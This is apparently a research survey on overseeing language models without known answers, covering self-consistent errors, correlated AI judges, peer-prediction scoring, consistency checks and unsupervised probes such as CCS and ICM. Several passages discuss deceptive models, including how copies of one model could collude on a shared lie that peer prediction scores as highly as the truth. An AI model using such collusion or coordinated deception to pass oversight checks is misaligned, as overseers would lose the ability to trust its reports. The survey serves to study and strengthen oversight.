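For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a passage into claims and have a model write questions for each claim that the claim would answer. They then sample new answers to those questions. Every sample has to address the claim, which avoids one weakness of SelfCheckGPT.

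The researchers say that their method detects only "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. It does not help if a model has learned a common misconception, makes systematic reasoning errors or lies in pursuit of a reward.

### Wrong answers that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often such errors occur and how well existing methods find them. For each question, they took a model's answer with the randomness turned off and then drew 15 more samples. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

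They counted both kinds of error in nine models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. Suppose that in 1,000 answers a small model makes 300 errors and a larger model makes 120, and that 60 of each model's errors are self-consistent. Checking for agreement between samples would miss a fifth of the small model's errors and half of the larger model's.

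The table shows the AUROC of several detection methods for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on science questions. The last two rows use a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise errors from a model's internal activity.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
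| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe reading the same model | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes reading the same model and a second one | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy falls to 0.46 partly because self-consistent errors, by definition, have an entropy of about zero, and no right answer can score lower. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so they can score higher than the errors and look more suspicious. The falls in the other rows are more informative because those methods do not compare samples. They suggest that an error the model always repeats also looks more like knowledge in other ways.

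Drawing more samples would not solve this, because it only improves the estimate of how often the model gives each answer. If the model nearly always gives the same wrong answer, the additional samples will mostly agree on it too. Rewarding agreement in training is also risky, since a model can earn the reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

### Newer measurements

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew three samples per question and counted an error as repeated if at least two of the answers matched, a much looser test than Tan and colleagues'. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" all three times, but the right answer was football.

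Between 16% and 77% of the wrong answers were repeated errors, depending on the model and the questions. Disagreement between samples detected these with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55, compared with 0.80 to 0.96 for errors that varied. Darshan and colleagues point out that this comparison is nearly circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. When they kept the same groups but compared the wording or meaning of the whole responses, the gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but it remained for every model and set of questions.

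*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) studied models that judge other models' answers, asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote. For judges from the Qwen3 family, the correlation between the errors of repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, so a second vote was almost a copy of the first. The correlation was lower for the newer MiniMax judges, at about 0.66 to 0.71. A formula that assumed independent votes misjudged the accuracy of the majority vote by a median of 8 to 9 percentage points, while one that included the correlation was off by less than 1.

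None of these studies counts self-consistent errors in the strongest current models. The trend with model size in Tan and colleagues' results suggests that such errors will persist, but the largest models they tested date from 2024.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for signs of these errors inside the model. They add slight random noise to the numbers that represent the question and measure the effect on the gradient, which shows how a small change to the model's parameters would make its answer more or less probable. They hypothesise that a fact learned from many contexts has broad support in the network, so the gradient hardly changes, while a memorised error depends on a few fragile patterns. They report that this method detects confident errors better than entropy does. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which a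 developer has but a customer usually does not. If the hypothesis is right, the method may still miss a popular misconception, since a model can learn that from many contexts too.

Two other studies conclude that repeated errors call for outside evidence. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes comparison with such evidence as the most direct way to detect wrong knowledge, and *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) suggests fact-checking or removing unreliable training data. Neither approach helps much when the overseer has no source to check a claim against. The overseer can instead ask different questions whose answers should be logically related, or ask a different model.

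### A second model as a witness

A second model is useful if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Darshan and colleagues also found that repetition depends on the model as well as the question. Of 347 questions that two of their models both got wrong, the first model repeated its error on 248, but the second repeated its error on only 67 of those.

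Tan and colleagues used this to build the combined probe in the last row of the table. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, whose internal activity a separate probe reads. The final score is

(1 − *λ*) × (score from the first model) + *λ* × (score from the second model),

where the researchers choose *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, by testing which value works best. For Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. When the probes had learned from trivia questions instead of science questions, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

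Much of the gain may come from the second model being more capable. For errors by Qwen2.5 7B, a probe using only the activity of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC of 0.874, and adding Qwen's own activity raised this only to 0.879. Second models with 3 billion parameters gave smaller gains, from 0.825 to about 0.84 or 0.85. These smaller gains are the better guide for someone overseeing the most capable model available, who has no stronger model to consult. The probes also need labelled examples of right and wrong answers, so the method still depends on ground truth.

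### What a panel's vote is worth

With several models, an overseer can take a vote. Suppose three judges each answer two-option questions with 80% accuracy. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If they all make the same errors, the second and third judges add nothing.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
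| The majority is right | 89.6% | 80% |
| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 20% |
| A unanimous verdict is right | 98.5% | 80% |

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the individual judges. Suppose that each pair of judges in a panel of three is wrong together on a different 10% of the questions. Each judge is then wrong on 20% of the questions, but the majority is wrong on 30%.

Researchers summarise this dependence as the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

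*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.4, no number of judges is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Their judges included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies.

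| Panel and task | Average judge | Majority, if independent | Actual majority | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, three-way verdicts (Kohli) | 68% | 94% | 72% | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, general responses (Hossain and colleagues) | 66% | 78% | 71% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, general responses (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 98% | 93% | 1.4 |
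| The same three, responses about safety (Hossain and colleagues) | 71% | 80% | 68% | 1.4 |

Kohli simulated the independent case for the nine models. The other figures in that column follow from the judges' average accuracy.

On general responses, the three leading models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each question hardly changed the correlation, which suggests that the leading models were not simply failing on the hardest questions. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause. Errors were about as closely correlated among judges from different companies as among three judges from Google, so using several companies' models did not make the judges independent.

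The leading models shared few errors with the small open ones. A panel of both kinds was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models alone, because the small models made too many errors.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and on about half of those they answered "contradiction".

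Some of these may not be errors. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and deliberately included many items that the annotators disagreed on. The models may all draw the line between "contradicted" and "neither" more strictly than the annotators did.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a judge with a different design would make different mistakes. It compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer but write no text, with ordinary language models on tasks such as grading essays. On the first decision model's 84 most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50%. For the second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

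An overseer could accept the first judge's confident verdicts and send only the doubtful ones to another model. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, this saved money but hardly improved accuracy, because the other judges shared many of the first judge's confident mistakes. Human raters had disagreed on most of the items that the first judge confidently got wrong, so some of the judges' agreement here too may reflect a different standard of grading.

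These results may not conflict with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because the tasks differ. Two models can get a trivia question wrong in different ways, but two judges choosing between two options must give the same answer if both are wrong. The models in the judging studies are also newer and more capable, and Hossain and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A second model is therefore more useful for checking a specific invented fact than for checking a judgement about quality or safety. Shared mistakes also limit juries of people, but an overseer can at least choose jurors with different training and experience.

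### Scoring reports by how well they predict other reports

Votes reward a model for agreeing with the majority, even when it has good reason to think the majority is wrong. Peer prediction is a family of scoring methods that instead try to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. These methods score each person's report by its statistical relation to other people's reports.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is "more common than collectively predicted". In simplified form, its score is

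log(share of people who gave the answer / share that people predicted).

In an example from Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004), seven people out of ten prefer painting A and three prefer painting B. Suppose the group predicted, on average, 80% for A and 20% for B. Then B scores ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41 and A scores ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ −0.13. B scores higher, even though it is the minority answer, because more people chose it than the group predicted.

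The scoring rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about others' opinions. People who prefer B usually give a higher estimate of how common B is than people who prefer A. They therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate B, so answering B gives them the best expected score, even if they know it is a minority view. The argument assumes that other people are honest too. MIT's page *Bayesian truth serum* lists applications to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasts.

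Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, then estimates again after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is

log(probability after reading its answer) − log(probability before).

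Each participant's total comes from repeating this with every other participant. The expert can be weak because it only has to judge how one answer relates to another, not know which is right.

In the main experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second stage recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers. It worked better than rewarding the model according to an ordinary judge's verdicts, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, ordinary judges did worse than guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive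 model was over 100 times larger than the expert.

### Why honesty can be stable, and why a shared lie can be too

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. An example shows how honesty can be an equilibrium. Two advisers look at the arrivals log separately. The ferry is equally likely to have been late or on time, and each adviser reads the log correctly 90% of the time. Their readings therefore match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

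Suppose the expert expects honest reports. Before reading the first adviser's report, it gives each possible report from the second a 50% chance. Afterwards it gives a matching report 82% and the opposite one 18%. If both advisers are honest, the first one's average score is

0.82 × ln(0.82/0.5) + 0.18 × ln(0.18/0.5) ≈ 0.22.

If the first adviser reports the opposite of what it read, the two reports match only 18% of the time and its average score falls to −0.75. So an adviser that expects the other to be honest scores highest by being honest too.

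But if both advisers report the opposite of what they read, their reports still match 82% of the time, and each scores 0.22. An adviser who switches to honesty while the other keeps lying scores −0.75. The shared lie is therefore an equilibrium with the same score as the truth, because the score compares the reports with each other and not with the log.

| What the two advisers do | Average score for each |
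|---|---|
| Both report what they read | 0.22 |
| One does, and the other reports the opposite | −0.75 |
| Both report the opposite | 0.22 |
| Both always say "late", and the expert expects honest reports | 0.49 |
| Both always say "late", and the expert knows it | 0 |
| Both repeat the same baseless rumour, and the expert knows their reports always match | 0.69 |

Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof assumes that the participants and the expert begin with the same beliefs about how answers relate. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large and varied groups, in which honesty is approximately an equilibrium. The scores also depend on whether the expert understands the advisers' strategy. In the table row where both advisers always say "late", an expert that expects honest reports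 scores them too highly, while one that understands their strategy gives them zero because it could already predict their reports.

The rumour falls outside the theorem, which assumes that each participant's report depends only on its own private answer. In the example, the rumour is equally likely to be "late" or "on time" and is unrelated to the ferry's actual timing. Two advisers who repeat it agree perfectly, so they score higher than two who read the log carefully but sometimes make mistakes. A misconception that several models learned from the same training text could have the same effect without any intention to deceive.

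The outcome also depends on how many participants are honest. If three of four advisers are honest and the fourth reports the opposite of what it read, the honest ones score −0.10 on average and the liar scores −0.75. If three tell the same kind of lie and one is honest, the scores are reversed, so the honest adviser comes last. Qiu and colleagues' training experiment had one deceptive participant among four, so it tested the favourable case of an honest majority.

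Their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, and they describe collusion as a challenging problem that needs further research. Copies of one model may not have to communicate to collude, because they will tend to choose the same lie in the same situation.

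## Testing whether a model's answers fit together

Suppose a model always gives the same wrong arrival time for a ferry. Asking again won't expose the error, but asking related questions might. If the model's answers are that the ferry left at 9:10, that the crossing took 70 minutes and that the ferry arrived at 10:30, at least one answer is wrong, because 70 minutes after 9:10 is 10:20. The overseer can detect the inconsistency without the arrivals log but can't tell from it which answer is wrong.

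Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) state the principle in general terms in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If people can verify how some questions are related, they can tell how the correct answers must be related. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can check any single answer.

The rules of probability provide many relations that a model's answers must satisfy. For example, the probability that tomorrow's ferry will be late and the probability that it won't be late must add up to 1. If a model gives 0.60 and 0.55, which add up to 1.15, at least one of them must be wrong, so failing the check proves there is an error. Passing is only weak evidence that the forecast is any good, because a model that gives 0.90 and 0.10 would also pass with the two numbers swapped.

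### Mistakes that a novice can see

Chess programs play far better than any human, so people can't reliably judge a program's evaluation of a single position. But anyone who knows the rules can tell that some pairs of positions must be equally good. If a player has only one legal move, for example, the likely result of the game is the same before and after that move. Rotating the board also makes no difference if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

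Fluri and colleagues ran such checks on Leela Chess Zero, a program that scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 tests with rotated or mirrored boards, and in 0.05% of 400,000 forced moves. These rare failures can be serious. In one position from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, but its estimate fell to zero once that move was played.

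Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that deliberately looked for inconsistent evaluations found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

They then tested two language models, both now obsolete, on questions about the future. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

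| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities, such as sports records, only move one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the large failures on reworded questions. GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor on the simple rules but not on Bayes' rule, so harder checks may still find errors as models improve.

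Reducing one kind of inconsistency did not reduce the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, large failures on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and consistency with Bayes' rule did not improve.

The same approach works for legal decisions, where even experts may disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with changed criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. They also tested a model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings of no violation.

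### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

If consistency also predicted accuracy, developers could use it to compare forecasters without waiting for the outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this with ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They measured each violation by its arbitrage, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

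They treat each forecast as a price in a market. A trader who moves a price from *p* to *p*′ earns ln *p*′ − ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*′) − ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The trader picks new prices that guarantee the largest possible profit whatever happens. If the forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its negation probability *q*, that profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

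For forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55, the trader moves the prices to about 0.53 and 0.47 and is certain to earn about 0.023. For 0.90 and 0.10, the guaranteed profit is zero. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, and forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 allow roughly that much. The measure penalises inconsistency more heavily near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they allow a profit of 0.057.

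The researchers built forecasters from eight language models and tested them on questions whose outcomes were known but came after the models' training data ended. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, for which lower is better. A correlation of 1 would mean that inaccuracy rose in exact proportion to inconsistency. The last row replaces inconsistency with the models' error rates on the college-level questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark.

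| Predictor of inaccuracy | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on general exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The simple check on negation predicted it well on only one set, and on the other, more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Together, the ten checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary exam did. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. They also tested few forecasters, and nobody could have picked the best check without knowing the outcomes.

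The correlation may also break down once developers optimise for consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and replaced its answers with the prices the trader would choose, so 0.60 in the example would become 0.53. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules. A forecaster can pass several of the checks, including the one on negation, by giving every event a 50% chance.

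### Looking for consistency inside the model

A model may also give false answers even though it contains the information needed to answer correctly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for consistency in a model's internal activity instead of its written answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs a set of yes-or-no questions but no correct answers:

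1. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts is true and the other is false.
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to stop the next step from simply detecting which word was added.
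4. Train a probe that turns each text's activations into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true.

Call these numbers *p*(yes) and *p*(no). Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all the questions, of

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))]².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, but with this term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything. The second term prevents this by penalising the smaller of the two numbers, so the probe has to give one of the texts a number near zero. The first term is still needed because the second alone would let the probe output zero for both texts.

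| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 does exactly as well as one that outputs 0.1 and 0.9. The method can therefore sort questions into two groups, but the formula doesn't determine which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so their evaluation used the correct answers for this one decision. They suggest that questions joining two statements with "and" could identify the "yes" group without correct answers.

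CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten sets of questions and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers placed wrongly answered questions before the real one, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers did not test models that were actively lying.

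A simpler method did almost as well. It takes the difference between each pair's activations and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences vary most. This scored 70.1% without the consistency formula, which suggests that most of the success came from pairing the texts.

### Why other features pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a model's activity besides truth would be consistent in this way.

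The proof takes only a few lines. Let *h* be any such feature, for example 1 if the question mentions a ferry and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a probe with *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*. The first term of the formula is

[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0.

The second term is also zero, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and it answers "yes" to exactly the questions that mention a ferry.

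A second theorem shows how to make any probe, including an imperfect one, follow some other pattern of answers. On each question where the probe's answer differs from that pattern, both its outputs are replaced with 1 minus their value. The new probe has the same loss, provided the second term of the formula treats 0 and 1 symmetrically.

These theorems prove that such probes exist, but training might not find them, and a simple probe might not be able to represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. In one, they gave the model film reviews and used CCS to sort them into positive and negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

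Because real data rarely contains anything so artificial, they also added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. In a subtler version, the text explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes then misclassified the company texts, as Alice would, but did well on other topics.

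Farquhar and colleagues expect similar problems with methods that add more consistency rules. A language model needs to represent what different people believe in order to predict what they will write, and those beliefs may be consistent too.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement that the answers to many different questions should help to predict one another. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of claims as true or false and gives the labels the score

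*α* × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

For each claim, the method gives the model all the other claims with their labels, and the model assigns a probability to this claim's label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The number *α* sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to contradictions. The researchers supply simple rules for identifying contradictions. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right.

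If the labels mark the correct solutions to maths problems as true, a model that can recognise correct solutions can easily predict each label from the others. Random labels score badly because they follow no pattern. Labelling everything "true" would make the labels very predictable but create many contradictions.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

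1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model considers most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the two claims involved and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if it improves the overall score. If it lowers the score by *d*, keep it with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.
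5. Repeat from step 2, then use the finished labels to train the model or as examples in its prompt.

Accepting some changes for the worse helps the search escape a poor set of labels. The search has about a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the start, but only about a 6% chance after 100 steps.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models from 2024 on these labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or answer keys.

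| Task | Trained on other labels | Trained on ICM's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% | not tested |

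The blog posts are the most relevant to oversight because people labeled only 60% of them correctly. ICM labeled nearly 80% correctly, so it drew out an ability that the model would not have learned from human labels.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model since superseded. They trained its reward model on 5,000 pairs of responses labelled by ICM. On average, the assistant scored as well as one whose reward model was trained on human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and programming. Another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so this comparison does not show that the ICM-trained one was more truthful.

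ICM can find only distinctions that already stand out to the model. It did no better than chance when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. This failure is harmless because nobody would expect a model to guess such a preference. It would be more worrying if ICM found a distinction that stands out to the model more than truth does.

### Why coherence might lead to accurate answers

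In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that a method without correct answers can compete with one that has them because the correct information comes from the model's original training. Optimizing for coherence then selects the set of answers that this training makes most probable as a whole.

They define the coherence of a set of answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ as

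log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ given *a*₁) + … + log₂ P(*a*ₖ given all the earlier answers).

This is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. ICM's score differs slightly because ICM predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones.

Their example is guessing which sauces somebody puts on burgers and fries. There is a 30% chance that the person uses mayonnaise on both. Mustard is the most probable sauce for burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is the most probable for fries, but the probability of that combination is only 17.5%. Choosing the most probable answer to each question separately therefore misses the most probable pair. The coherence of the mayonnaise pair is log₂ 0.3, or about −1.7, compared with −2.5 for mustard and ketchup.

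Without the minus sign, coherence is the number of bits needed to describe the answers using the model's probabilities. Coherent answers are therefore ones the model can describe briefly. Qiu and colleagues proved that if *N* of the questions have known answers, chosen at random, the difference between accuracy on those and accuracy on all the questions is at most

√((2*L* + log₂ e + log₂(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*),

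where *L* is the description length in bits and *δ* is the probability that the bound fails. With 1,000 known answers and *δ* = 0.05, the difference is at most 15 percentage points if the answers take 20 bits to describe, and at most 32 points if they take 100. A short description leaves less room to fit the known answers by luck.

The bound is useless if *N* is zero, as it may be for an overseer of unverifiable claims. Qiu and colleagues reply that the model's training data serves as the known answers. They argue that optimising coherence alone is then enough, but this remains a conjecture. They proved that the prior closest to the process that generates the true answers gives the best worst-case guarantee, which favours using a pretrained model. However, they caution that this doesn't make coherence the best method in practice.

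Their experiments are small. When a model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems in light of one another, its accuracy rose from 25% to 36%. Accuracy peaked about halfway through each run, at 46% on average, but a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop. Many rounds of revision also sometimes made the text unnatural.

In another test, the researchers had GPT-5 write correct solutions to hard maths problems and convincing but wrong ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the correct ones when it read them one at a time. But correct solutions to related problems raised one another's probability more than deceptive ones did, so the correct solutions had higher coherence scores. It is unclear whether this would work against a model trained to deceive, which could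 learn to make its false answers support one another.

### Three harder tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier experiments were too easy. In most of them, truth was the feature that stood out most, about half the claims were true, and every claim had a definite answer. The researchers built datasets that lacked each of these advantages.

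The researchers tested CCS, PCA and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute. In that method, the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. They also trained a probe on easy claims with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, to see whether it worked on harder ones. For the probes trained without labels, the researchers used the correct answers to decide which end of the scale meant "true", which gave them some help they would not have in real use.

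Features that stand out more than truth can make these methods less accurate. In one dataset, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

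Another dataset contained political statements, each marked for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about the statements' accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. An overseer who could not check the statements might mistake these labels for judgements about accuracy.

**Unbalanced data.** Most of what a safety monitor checks is harmless, so its training data may contain few or no examples of what the monitor is meant to catch. This could defeat CCS in particular. If every claim in the training data is true, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false. CCS subtracts each group's average to remove the difference between the two words, and in this case that also removes the difference between true and false.

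CCS and PCA became much less accurate when trained only on correct maths solutions. But when trained only on incorrect solutions, which should cause the same problem, they did at least as well as with balanced data.

A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on easy claims had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter model. With balanced training data, CCS reached 0.75 on the smaller model.

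**Questions without an answer.** The researchers mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low, and political statements in the middle. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths solutions. This share would be close to 100% for an ideal method and 50% for one that gave both kinds of claim the same spread of scores. It was below 60% for every method, even those that were good at telling right maths solutions from wrong ones. The two kinds of text are so different that some methods may simply have separated maths from politics.

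### How much the remedies helped

One proposed remedy is to combine many probes in the hope that some of them track truth. The researchers took either random probes or the main directions that PCA found and added them to a group one at a time, first reversing a probe's answers if it disagreed with the group on at least half of the examples. The other remedy trains a probe jointly on the CCS formula and on easy claims with known answers, so that the easy claims rule out features such as political leaning. The researchers also combined the two remedies, giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy claims.

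Only combinations of PCA probes gave the political statements labels that matched factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. But on the computer commands, neither remedy did as well as the simple probe trained on easy claims. Both also failed to fix the overconfidence about political values. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the remedies sometimes help but are not reliable.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier remedy. It groups similar activations and subtracts each group's average to remove distracting features before probing. Canavan and colleagues found that it did not appreciably improve results when a professor endorsed one of the solutions.

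## What cannot be detected without known truths and falsehoods

Every method described so far bases its verdict on something the overseer can observe, such as a debate transcript, a set of sampled answers or a model's internal activity. Suppose a claim is true in one situation and false in another, but both situations would produce exactly the same observations. A detector that uses only those observations gives the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

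Adding randomness doesn't help. If the detector flags the claim with probability *r*, the detector is wrong with probability *r* when the claim is true and 1 − *r* when the claim is false. These error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. An overseer who knows that the claim is true in 90% of such situations can be right 90% of the time by always accepting it, but will miss every falsehood.

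The argument shows only that a method needs some observation that would probably be different if the claim were false. A particular falsehood may still be detectable.

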